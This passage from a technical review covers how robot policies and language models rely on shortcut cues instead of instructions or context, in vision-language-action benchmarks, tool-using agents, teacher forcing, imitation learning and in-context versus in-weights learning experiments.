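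Gerigk and colleagues devised a training method called task scrubbing to increase the influence of language. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the model's visual representation alone. The classifier learns to reduce its error as usual, but the visual part of the model receives the same signal with its sign reversed, so it changes in ways that increase the error. The visual cues to the task keep shifting, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide than they are. After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the images, so scrubbing changed which information the model used without removing the visual information about the task.

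As a comparison, the researchers directly penalised attention to the image, which pushed the language share above 90 per cent in every model they tested. The table shows results on the crossed bowl tasks as percentages.

| Model | Scrubbing: success | Scrubbing: follows view | Attention penalty: success | Attention penalty: follows view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 73 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 64 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
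| π0 | 48 | 0 | 3 | 68 |
| π0.5 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 79 |

With the penalty, π0 still followed the view in 68 per cent of crossed episodes. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure of how information flows. The result also counts against language share, which does not measure attention but was also high in these models. One weakness of language share is that its formula uses absolute values, so a change of instruction that moved h in the wrong direction would raise the share as much as one that moved it in the right direction. The measure also covers only the first frame, while the robot acts over many.

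In one of three runs, scrubbing failed to stop π0.5 from following the view, and that model's success on matched episodes fell from 66 to 45 per cent. The researchers also chose the strength of the scrubbing signal for each model partly by the model's success on crossed episodes, which requires knowing the cue. The scores are therefore probably better than someone who did not know the cue would get.

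### Changing the instruction in a fixed scene

A tester who does not know which cue a robot follows can keep the scene the same and change only the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives 50 new instructions in familiar scenes, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background in training. The robot's behaviour counts as faithful if it does the new task and as biased if it does the task it learned for that scene.

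| Model | Original tasks | Original tasks, no instruction | New instruction: does new task | New instruction: does old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three models complete over 94 per cent of the original tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT completes most of them even without an instruction. But one group of tasks shares a single scene, so a model cannot infer the goal from the image. Without an instruction, no model completes more than 10.2 per cent of these tasks.

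Changing the instruction is a better test of whether a model uses it than removing it. π0 completed the original task 45.0 per cent of the time when the instruction named a different one, but only 18.5 per cent of the time when there was no instruction. The lower figure alone would suggest that π0 relies heavily on language, but an empty instruction is an unusual input that may disrupt a model whatever it relies on. The two sets of scenes were also not identical, which may explain part of the gap.

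Low scores on the new tasks could also mean that the robots cannot perform them. Fang, Feng and colleagues therefore removed the object of the old task from some scenes and kept the new instruction. Average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, so the robots could do many tasks that they had failed to attempt. Part of the gain may come from having one object fewer to confuse or obstruct the robots. Removing an object unrelated to either task would measure that part.

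They also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining. The robot computes one action with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without), with ω > 1.

π0.5's success on new tasks rose from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent when a separately trained model supplied the action without language. OpenVLA-OFT's rose only from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent, while its completion of old tasks fell from 78.6 to 41.0 per cent. Most of the lost old-task completions became plain failures, so a fall in old-task completions does not by itself show that a robot has begun to follow instructions.

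*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes in which the image alone never determines the task. Every scene contains at least two objects or destinations that the robot could reasonably choose, but only one fits the instruction. The paper reports how often the robot reaches the right object separately from how often it lifts it, because failing to lift the right object is a control problem. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 reached the object of the named category in 76 per cent of episodes but lifted it in only 17 per cent, so a score for completed tasks would have hidden how often it chose correctly.

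Reach rates should be compared with chance. In the category test, the target is one of six objects, so π0.5's 82 per cent is far above the 17 per cent expected from random choice. In the spatial test, the robot must choose between two objects of the same kind, such as a cup to the left of a bowl and another cup elsewhere. The four models reached the right one in 36 to 51 per cent of episodes. A robot that followed the word "cup" but ignored "to the left of" would reach it about half the time, so these scores are no evidence that any model used the spatial phrase.

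Zhao, Li and colleagues also ran π0.5 on 100 fixed scenes with five kinds of instruction. The model reached the named object in 74 per cent of scenes with the original instruction and in 72 per cent when the instruction named another object in the scene. But it also reached for some object in every scene when the instruction was empty, and in 99 per cent when the instruction named an object that was not there. The instruction influenced which object the model reached for but hardly affected whether it reached for one, and a test with only valid instructions would have missed the second result.

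### What the training data must contain

π0.5 followed changed instructions much more often in *InstructMove* than in LIBERO-CF. The robots, scenes and scoring all differ, but so does the training. The *InstructMove* demonstrations come from scenes with several plausible targets, while each LIBERO scene usually goes with one task.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces shortcuts to how large robot datasets are assembled. Many laboratories contribute collections, each with its own room, camera position and short list of tasks, so the look of the room reveals which collection an episode came from. Three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a combined dataset of more than a million episodes, had to put a spoon on a towel, but all three picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurred only in another collection.

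The effect has a simple formula for two equally large collections that have no tasks or views in common. Let u be the task and v the view, and assume that within each collection every task occurs equally often with every view. Knowing the view reveals the collection, which is worth 1 bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of u and v, which gives

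normalised information = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of tasks and views inside the two collections. With one task and one view in each, C = 0 and the result is 1, so the view determines the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, C = 8 and the result is 1/3. The view still reveals the collection, but the model now needs the instruction to choose among four tasks.

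More variety in the training data helps only if the model still needs the instruction to tell which task to do. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera views from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own view, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero. Each view now identified a single task, so the model again didn't need the instruction.

Data that connect the collections are a more useful addition. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a physical robot, using one camera for one object and its instruction, and a second camera for another object and its instruction. When each object and instruction was tested with the other camera, π0 succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and human raters gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. Success rose to 75 per cent and the shortcut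 score fell to 0, although the training data still contained none of the tested combinations. Adding the same number of demonstrations without connecting the cameras would show how much of the gain came from having more training data.

Glossop and colleagues add alternative instructions to recorded data without running the robot again. Suppose a robot drove straight down a walkway. At a point where it could have turned, a vision-language model proposes another instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a matching simple command, "turn right". A small policy trained on simple commands then generates the movements. The training set now contains the same image with different instructions and actions, which raises I(a; ℓ | o), the mutual information between action and instruction given the observation.

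Human judges considered only about 70 per cent of the instructions added to the navigation data correct, but training on them still roughly doubled a mobile robot's success rate. Glossop and colleagues also added instructions to recordings of a robot arm, which roughly doubled the arm's success rate when the scene contained distracting objects. Without distractors, the task was clear from the image alone, and the arm did about as well with or without the added data. This difference is good evidence that the added data improved the arm's use of language and not just its grasping.

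### Formatting cues in tool-using agents

Text that accompanies only one kind of task during training can also make reading the task unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found that their language-model agent searched the web far more often for mathematics problems that carried a source tag, and that a formatting instruction had a similar effect. In one training run, every factual question ended with a request to put the final answer between answer tags, and no mathematics problem did. The agent later searched the web for 23.4 per cent of difficult mathematics problems with this request and 1.7 per cent without it.

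In the reverse arrangement, labels suggesting program code accompanied the mathematics problems in training, but they had almost no effect on whether the agent ran code on ordinary factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence: the agent improved steadily at answering factual questions with web search but hardly at all at the mathematics, so it had no successful habit to associate with the labels. The meaning of the label also seems to matter, since code labels attached to factual questions raised searching on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points.

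The strength of the match mattered as well. This table shows how much the formatting request increased searching on the difficult mathematics problems.

| Share of training examples with the request that were factual questions | Increase in searching (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The drop between 80 and 70 per cent looks like a threshold, but each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps. In other runs, the drop could occur elsewhere or be gradual. The competence explanation also rests on two tools, one that the agent learned to use and one that it did not.

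Rewarding only correct answers allows such habits to survive, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.5 for each tool call that a judge model considered unnecessary. With this penalty, the agent made almost no searches on mathematics problems, whether or not the cue was present. The penalty can be applied without knowing the cue in advance, but it depends on the judge's decisions about which tool calls are necessary.

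### Correct earlier outputs as a cue

Earlier items in a model's output can also take the place of the instruction. During training, a language model normally predicts each item from the correct earlier items, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it predicts from the items it produced itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task in which this difference is decisive.

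In a small version, two paths leave node 7:

7 → 2 → 4 → 9 and 7 → 3 → 8 → 1.

The model receives the six connections in random order, together with the instruction to go from 7 to 9. The correct answer is 7, 2, 4, 9.

| Supplied in training | Next node | Simplest way to predict it | Uses the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | trace the path back from 9 | yes |
| 7, 2 | 4 | find the connection that starts at 2 | no |
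| 7, 2, 4 | 9 | find the connection that starts at 4 | no |

Only the first step requires the goal. A model that guesses this step and looks up the others predicts (½ + 1 + 1)/3, or 83 per cent, of the nodes correctly when it is given the correct earlier nodes. When it has to use its own predictions instead, it completes only half of the paths, because a wrong first step leads to the wrong end. With five paths of four nodes each, it predicts 80 per cent of the nodes correctly in the first case and completes 20 per cent of the paths in the second.

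Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the supplied nodes make it much harder for the model to learn to trace the path back, even though the first step still produces a training error. Tracing back takes several operations in a row, and only the complete chain gives the right first step. With five candidate operations at each of four stages, there would be 5⁴ = 625 possible chains, and a chain with one wrong operation would do no better than a guess. Predicting the later nodes could have trained the model on one operation at a time, but it has already learned an easier way to predict them from the supplied nodes.

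Transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, fitted the training answers perfectly after training on up to 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the correct path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of paths leaving the start. Choosing the first step at random would give the same score, so the models must have memorised the first steps of the training graphs.

To check for the lookup rule, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step. The models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. This confirms that they could look up connections, but it is weaker evidence that they did not use the goal. After a wrong first step, no valid continuation reaches the goal, so a model that used the goal might do the same. Their first-step accuracy of about 1/d is stronger evidence.

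Two changes to training support the explanation. The first had the models write the path in reverse, from 9 back to 7. Every step then had only one possible answer, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task. The second replaced the correct earlier nodes with an uninformative symbol, so the models could not use the lookup rule. They then learned to find the path on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs they could not even fit the training data.

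*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes this inconsistency but still counts the successes as evidence against teacher forcing. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports a more dependable remedy. A model trained to predict items from later items as well as earlier ones solved the path-finding task reliably. The failure therefore comes from the training method, not from transformers as such. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) restates the problem as a mismatch between training and use, in which one early error can lead to a series of others.

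A tester should therefore score answers that the model generates by itself, and report the model's accuracy at the point where it first has to use the task information. If the tester supplies the correct earlier items and averages accuracy over all items, a model that guesses can look competent.

### Copying the previous action

Robots and driving systems that learn by imitation face a similar problem, because an expert's last action is often the best single predictor of the next. Suppose a driver holds each action, such as braking, for 20 time steps before changing it. A model that always repeats the previous action predicts 95 per cent of the driver's actions correctly. On the road, the previous action is the model's own, so the model never starts or stops braking.

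A model may see the previous action only indirectly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's actions well without looking for pedestrians. It then drives worse than a model that cannot see the dashboard, despite having more information.

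De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the previous action to the model's input in two simple control tasks and three video games. In the games, the action appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, this improved the model's predictions of the expert's moves on held-out demonstrations but lowered its score when it played. They also cite figures from an earlier study in which models learned to drive in a realistic video game, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

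| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with history predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse on every measure. This pattern is a warning sign of copying, but a history can also contain information that a driver needs, such as the car's speed. A more direct test sets the previous action by hand and leaves the scene unchanged. If a pedestrian is in the road and the previous action is set to accelerating, a model that responds to the scene will brake, while a model that copies the previous action will accelerate. If the road is empty and the previous action is set to braking, the first model will accelerate and the second will brake.

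De Haan and colleagues propose using such interventions to find out which inputs matter. They train a single network to work with any subset of its n inputs, which gives 2ⁿ policies. They then either run different policies and compare their rewards, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. In the two control tasks, running the policies identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Asking an expert did not work in the video games.

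Trying out untested policies in a real car is dangerous, so later work looked for ways to avoid it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, so it can train entirely on recorded demonstrations. It points out that de Haan and colleagues had themselves added the cue to simplified environments. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) also improves imitation without interacting with the environment, by discouraging reliance on incidental features of the image. It does not identify which features cause the expert's actions, so a tester would still have to vary the suspected cues to learn whether the model had stopped using them.

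## Training small models to compare learning from context and from weights

An experimenter who trains a small model from scratch chooses all of its training data, whereas someone testing a finished model can only guess which associations and cues the data contained. The experimenter can keep a class of objects out of training, which makes it certain that some answers cannot have come from the weights. The experimenter can also change one property of the data while holding the rest fixed, save the model at many points during training, and repeat the run with different starting weights.

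The drawback of these small models is that they are very different from large language models. The transformer in the best-known of these experiments has about 830,000 weights, takes only images and labels as input, and does one kind of task. Such an experiment can show that a training recipe can produce a behaviour, and often why. Finding out whether the same happens in a model trained on trillions of words requires separate evidence.

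### Two tests for the same model

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the model must predict. A character normally keeps the same numerical label throughout training.

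The training data mix two kinds of sequence. In a clustered, or "bursty", sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight context images. Another character also appears three times, so that the model cannot find the answer just by picking the most common label. In the other kind, the program draws every character at random, and the query's character is almost never in the context.

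A model can answer a clustered sequence by finding the matching images in it and copying their label, or by recalling the label from its weights. Both methods give the same answer, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them, but two tests can.

| Test | Context | Query | Right answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | four drawings each of two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random | one of the two characters | its label in the context | 1/2 |
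| In-weights | eight different familiar characters with their usual labels | another familiar character | its usual label | about 1/1,600 |

In the first test, the weights contain no link between the new characters and their labels, and the program assigns the labels again for every sequence, so the model can get the answer only from the context. In the second test, the context contains neither the query's character nor its label, so the model has to use its weights.

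The chance levels differ because the in-context test scores only the model's outputs for 0 and 1. If all 1,600 labels counted, chance would be 1/1,600, and a model that copied a random label from the context would look far better than chance by scoring 50 per cent.

### Which training data favour the context

Models trained with a larger share of clustered sequences did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. Even with 90 per cent of sequences clustered, in-context learning also needed many characters. It improved as Chan, Santoro and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 1,600, and again when they created 12,800 classes by rotating and flipping the images. With more classes, each one appears less often, which makes its label harder to memorise. Rarity explains only part of the effect, because the model with 1,600 classes memorised more slowly even after the same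 number of exposures to each class.

Two further changes had the same effect. One gave each character several possible labels but used only one of them within any sequence. The other increased the variation among drawings of the same character. Both changes make a stored link between image and label less useful or harder to learn.

In these experiments, the models learned from the context or from the weights, but not well from both. Skewed class frequencies changed that. Let r be a class's rank by frequency, and let its probability be

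p(r) ∝ 1/r^α.

All classes are equally common when α = 0. When α = 1, which is roughly the skew of words in natural languages, the ten most common of 12,800 classes make up about 29 per cent of the data. Models trained at α = 1 did well on the in-context test and also remembered the labels of those ten classes. Models learned only from context when there was no skew, and lost the ability to learn from context when the skew was much greater. They did not memorise the rare classes at any value of α.

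### New characters with familiar labels

The in-context test uses new characters but reuses the labels 0 and 1, which each belonged to a familiar character during training. In the skewed data, they belonged to the two most common characters. Because the program assigns the labels at random, a constant preference for one label cannot raise the score above 50 per cent, but it can lower the score of a model that does use the context. A poor result may therefore come from interference between a label's old and new meanings.

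The network has one output for each training label, so even a model that gets good results cannot produce a label it has never seen. Chan, Santoro and colleagues suggest building new labels from familiar pieces, as language models build words.

Counting only two outputs also hides any other answers a model would give, as in Kim and colleagues' image tests. When the researchers counted every label, the models trained at α = 1 did noticeably worse on the in-context test because they were less inclined to give either label from the context. Their two-label score is evidence that they can pick the right label when limited to those two, but not that they do so by default.

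### In-context learning that fades

Chan, Santoro and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only clustered sequences. In-context accuracy rose and then fell towards chance, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss, which measures prediction error on the training data, fell throughout.

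The context always contained the answer, so the models never had to stop using it. They had gradually stored the links between characters and labels, a much smaller set than the about 10²⁷ possible sequences. They had not memorised whole sequences, since at 32 per step they saw at most 1.6 billion of them.

In-context learning faded at every network depth tested. More classes, moderate skew and wider networks delayed the fading or made it more gradual. The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which discourages large weights by adding their squares to the loss. A suitable amount prevented fading throughout the runs, but left the model with little memory of the training labels. With too much regularisation, in-context learning still faded.

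Singh, Chan and colleagues also replaced the images with word-piece representations from Llama models. Whenever in-context learning appeared, it later faded, and with one set of starting weights it never appeared. This extends the result beyond images, but the task was still to match items with labels. Language has many rare words and a skewed distribution, both of which delay fading. The researchers suggest this may be why nobody had documented fading in large language models.

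### Memory that needs the label in view

The strategy that replaces in-context learning turned out to be more complicated than recall. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on shorter sequences, each with two image-label pairs and a query, and then ran four tests on it. In the table, character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, and the query is always X. A dash means the strategy predicts no particular answer.

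| Test | Context | Learning from context | Memory limited to labels in view | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | – | 24 |
| Flipped labels | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Label in view | V 24, W 31 | – | 24 | 24 |
| Label absent | V 30, W 31 | – | – | 24 |

By the end of training, the model scored 98.7 per cent when the context contained the right label, even though that label was beside the wrong character. It scored barely above chance when the label was absent. The model had stored in its weights which label belongs to which character, but used this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

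The original in-weights test can miss memorised labels because the right label never appears in the context. In clustered training sequences, the right label always appears there, so a model can learn to answer only with labels in the context. It then fails the test even if it has memorised thousands of labels. Adding the "label in view" test addresses this problem.

When the labels are flipped, the two strategies give different answers. The model followed the context early in training and the stored labels late in training. In between, it scored about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give. But at that stage it did well on both the "new labels" and "label in view" tests, so it was using a mixture of the two strategies.

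### Competition and help between the strategies

The two strategies also shared parts of the network. In the usual circuit for copying from context, an attention head in the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it. A head in the second layer then finds the label whose image matches the query and copies it. As the model switched strategy, the first-layer heads began attending to their own position instead of the preceding item, while the second layer hardly changed.

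Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether one strategy helps the other by training a network on sequences whose labels were reassigned each time, so that only the context was useful. The network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it a fixed second layer from a model that had finished the ordinary training. A second layer from a model whose training gave it no reason to learn from context also worked, but only if it came from a limited period in the middle of that training. In-context learning therefore appeared more easily when the data also allowed the strategy that later replaced it.

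A small mathematical model reproduces this history. Its loss is

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖².

Here a, b, c and d are lists of numbers that the model learns, the asterisks mark their target values, and the products are tensor products, which multiply every entry of one list by every entry of the others. (This α is unrelated to the skew above.) The context strategy consists of a, b and c, and the memory strategy uses the same b and c but has d in place of a. The last term penalises having both a and d. Because μ is positive, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero. But d has 160 entries and a has 20, so a is faster to learn. In simulations, a nearly reaches its target and then returns to zero as d replaces it.

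The model implies that in-context learning should last if μ is zero, that is, if matching against the context works as well as memory. Matching is probably at a disadvantage because the context shows a different drawing of the query's character, which makes the match imperfect. The researchers therefore trained on sequences whose context contained the identical drawing. In-context learning then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This is good evidence for the explanation because the prediction came before the experiment, although in-context learning could still fade in a longer run of the larger model.

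### When memory starves the context circuit

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derive the competition mathematically for a simplified transformer that predicts the second item of a pair. They reduce its learning to four quantities, three for the circuit that copies from context and one for stored associations. In their experiments, the stored associations form first. After that, questions the model can already answer from them produce almost no error, and so almost no gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights.

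Let f_r be the share of queries about rare items, which the model cannot memorise, and f_v the share of common items whose partner in the context differs from the usual one. Once memory is well established, the gradient for the context circuit shrinks to approximately

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

times its original size. If both shares are 10 per cent, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the circuit learns from about a fifth of the signal. If both are zero, it gets none. This agrees with a result from Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues: once a model had fully formed the memory strategy, switching it to clustered data no longer produced in-context learning. Clustering works the other way. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the gradient grows about b-fold.

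In the Omniglot experiments, by contrast, in-context learning came first. One plausible reason is that memorising takes longer there, because the model has to store 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each. Musat and colleagues assume that all associations are interchangeable, so a single quantity can strengthen all of them at once. Their data also include queries that only the context can answer, so the context circuit remains useful.

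In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the conflict between learning from context and learning from weights by changing the network. They found that ordinary transformers could not easily represent both the query's own identity and the information from the context in the same place. Their network, CoQE, processes the two separately. It stores a list of numbers for each class and temporarily replaces that list if the class appears in the context.

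With suitable random noise in training, CoQE scored 91.2 per cent on the in-context test and 89.3 per cent on the in-weights test. Without the noise, it scored 55.1 and 99.6 per cent, so separating context from query did not produce the balance on its own. On representations from Llama 3.2 1B, CoQE scored 80.1 per cent in context and 97.3 per cent in weights, against 50.0 and 99.1 per cent for an ordinary transformer. These runs lasted 100,000 steps, a small fraction of the time in which Singh, Chan and colleagues saw in-context learning fade. The results show that both abilities can coexist at that point, but not that they would continue to. The design also needs an input that divides cleanly into context and query.

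### One checkpoint does not settle the matter

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Testing it can show what that copy does, but the same training recipe may produce a model that learns from context at one checkpoint and relies on memory at another. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a further case, in which a model trained on an intermediate number of tasks could generalise for a while and later overfit to those tasks.

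Measuring at a single checkpoint is especially likely to mislead when comparing training recipes, because a difference may only mean that one model develops faster. After the same training, Chen and colleagues found stronger in-context learning in a 12-layer transformer than in a 4-layer one. But Singh, Chan and colleagues, who followed whole training runs, found that depth had no consistent effect on the peak of in-context learning or on its fading.

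The experimenter should therefore run both kinds of test at many checkpoints, spaced more widely as training goes on, and report the length of the longest run. Tracking the loss can't replace these tests, because the loss fell while in-context learning disappeared. The experimenter also needs to train from several sets of starting weights, because Musat and colleagues found that small changes to these weights could determine which of three possible copying circuits formed in a three-layer transformer.

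### A rule or a resemblance?

A model that learns from its context may not have learned the intended rule. It may instead give the query the label of the examples most similar to it overall. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a method from psychology to distinguish use of the rule from use of overall similarity. Objects vary in colour and shape, but only colour determines the name. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep". The test item is always a green circle.

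| Condition | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Purple circle | Rule predicts | Resemblance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | dax | not shown | fep | either | either |
| New shape | dax | fep | not shown | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | dax | fep | fep | dax | either |

The cue-conflict condition has the same design as Si and colleagues' ambiguous demonstrations, and shows which feature the model uses more readily. In the partial-exposure condition, the purple diamond rules out shape as the basis for the names, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule does not use shape. A learner that relies on resemblance favours neither name for the green circle, because the green diamond and the purple circle each share one feature with it and the purple diamond shares none.

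The measure of reliance on resemblance is

accuracy with a new shape − accuracy with partial exposure.

Dasgupta and colleagues applied this to film reviews, with sentiment as the deciding feature and the word "film" as the irrelevant one. A small recurrent network that had never seen "film" classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. When half of the training reviews with the opposite sentiment contained the word, accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent, which gives a score of 0.54.

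That score of 30.1 per cent, compared with 50 for an undecided learner, probably overstates the network's reliance on resemblance. The network also found "film" much easier to learn than sentiment, since it scored only 19.7 per cent in the cue-conflict condition. Tests on photographs of faces give better evidence, because the difference remained, on average, after the researchers allowed for how easy each feature was to learn. In one case, the training data contained no blond men. Removing the blond women as well raised the model's accuracy at recognising blond men as male from 60.2 to 75.1 per cent, so the more varied data had made it worse at the new combination.

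In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave transformers the partial-exposure items in two ways. When the models learned the items in training, they always followed the rule. When the same items appeared only in the context, the models chose each of the two names about equally often. They did not choose a third available name, so they were not guessing at random among all the names.

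The contrast may be partly due to how the models had learned to use a context. Their earlier training had always included examples of the query's class, so matching whole items was enough. After training on sequences that required a rule, the models also applied rules to new items in the context. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that several ways of supplying information in the context all led to memorisation, and treats this as support for the same bias, not as an independent discovery.

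Unlike the small transformers, a 70-billion-parameter language model partly followed the rule from context when the items were colour and shape words and the names were nonsense words. A 7-billion-parameter model did so less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly at all. The researchers measured this against each model's answers in the cue-conflict condition, because the largest model already favoured colour. The small transformers' reliance on resemblance is therefore a poor guide to what larger language models do.

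### How resemblance can pass for use of the task

Attention makes it easy to answer by resemblance. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, show that a single attention layer can let every example vote for its own label, with more weight for examples closer to the query. Transformers that they trained on a classification task closely matched this method. Leaving out a final rescaling, the vote for label c is

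v(c) = Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) over examples labelled c / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) over all examples,

where sᵢ is the similarity of example i to the query and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Let s be the number of features that two objects share, and let τ = 0.5. In a test with four examples that match the query on both features and four that match on neither, the right label gets 98 per cent of the vote. For the green circle in the partial-exposure condition, "dax" gets 47 per cent and "fep" gets 53 per cent. This procedure easily passes the in-context test of Chan, Santoro and colleagues, but is close to chance when the task requires a rule.

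This procedure depends on how the examples pair items with labels, and its answers change if the tester flips the labels. But it does not identify which feature defines the task, so a border or background that the query shares with some examples counts as much as the colour. The control for copying from similar demonstrations also works here. The tester chooses queries whose closest matches have the wrong label.

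Matching of this sort does not require attention. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, simulated networks of chemical reactions whose rates depend on the context and the query. The final concentrations indicate which context item resembles the query. After training, the networks reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on classes absent from training. This does not contradict the results for the recurrent networks that Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained, which never exceeded chance on the in-context test. Those networks could also lower their error by memorising labels, whereas the chemical networks' training always rewarded finding a match.

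Floyd and colleagues scored new items from familiar classes separately from items of new classes. When training used few classes with little variation within each, accuracy stayed fairly high on the familiar classes but was low on the new ones. The networks had memorised the training classes, much as Yin and colleagues' network could memorise the standard poses of familiar objects.

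## Comparing a model's answers with ideal predictors

When a task has a known mathematical form, a tester can calculate the best possible answer under each explanation of the model's behaviour. One ideal predictor is restricted to the training tasks, and another allows for any task of the same kind. The tester gives the model and both predictors the same contexts, then measures which predictor's answers are closer to the model's.

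Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a list w of D coefficients. An example pairs an input x, also a list of D numbers, with the output y = w·x + noise, where w·x multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The context contains up to K examples of one task, and the model must predict the output for each new input.

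The researchers drew M training tasks once from a normal distribution and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and noise for each sequence. No sequence occurred twice, so the network could memorise the tasks but gained nothing from memorising sequences.

### The memorising predictor and ridge regression

The memorising predictor averages the M training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the context:

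ŵ_mem = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum over j covers the examples in the context, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. On the training tasks, no predictor has a lower expected squared error.

Ridge regression allows any task from the normal distribution:

ŵ_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X has one row per input, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters most when there are few examples. The resulting predictor is the best one for new tasks.

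Each predictor multiplies its estimate by the new input to get an answer ŷ. The distance between the model f and a predictor is

Δ = average of (1/KD) Σₖ (f(Sₖ) − ŷₖ)²,

where Sₖ is the context up to the k-th input and the average is over many sequences.

Suppose D = 1, the training tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The new task is w = 0.5, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The training tasks miss this output by 0.5 and 1.5, so their weights are proportional to e^(−0.5) and e^(−4.5), or 98.2 and 1.8 per cent. The memorising predictor therefore estimates w as 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. Ridge regression estimates it as 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

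The table extends the calculation to more examples and to a familiar task. Every example has x = 1 and happens to contain no noise.

| True task | Examples | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, w = 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| New, w = 0.5 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.44 |
| New, w = 0.5 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.49 |
| Familiar, w = 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Familiar, w = 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.98 |

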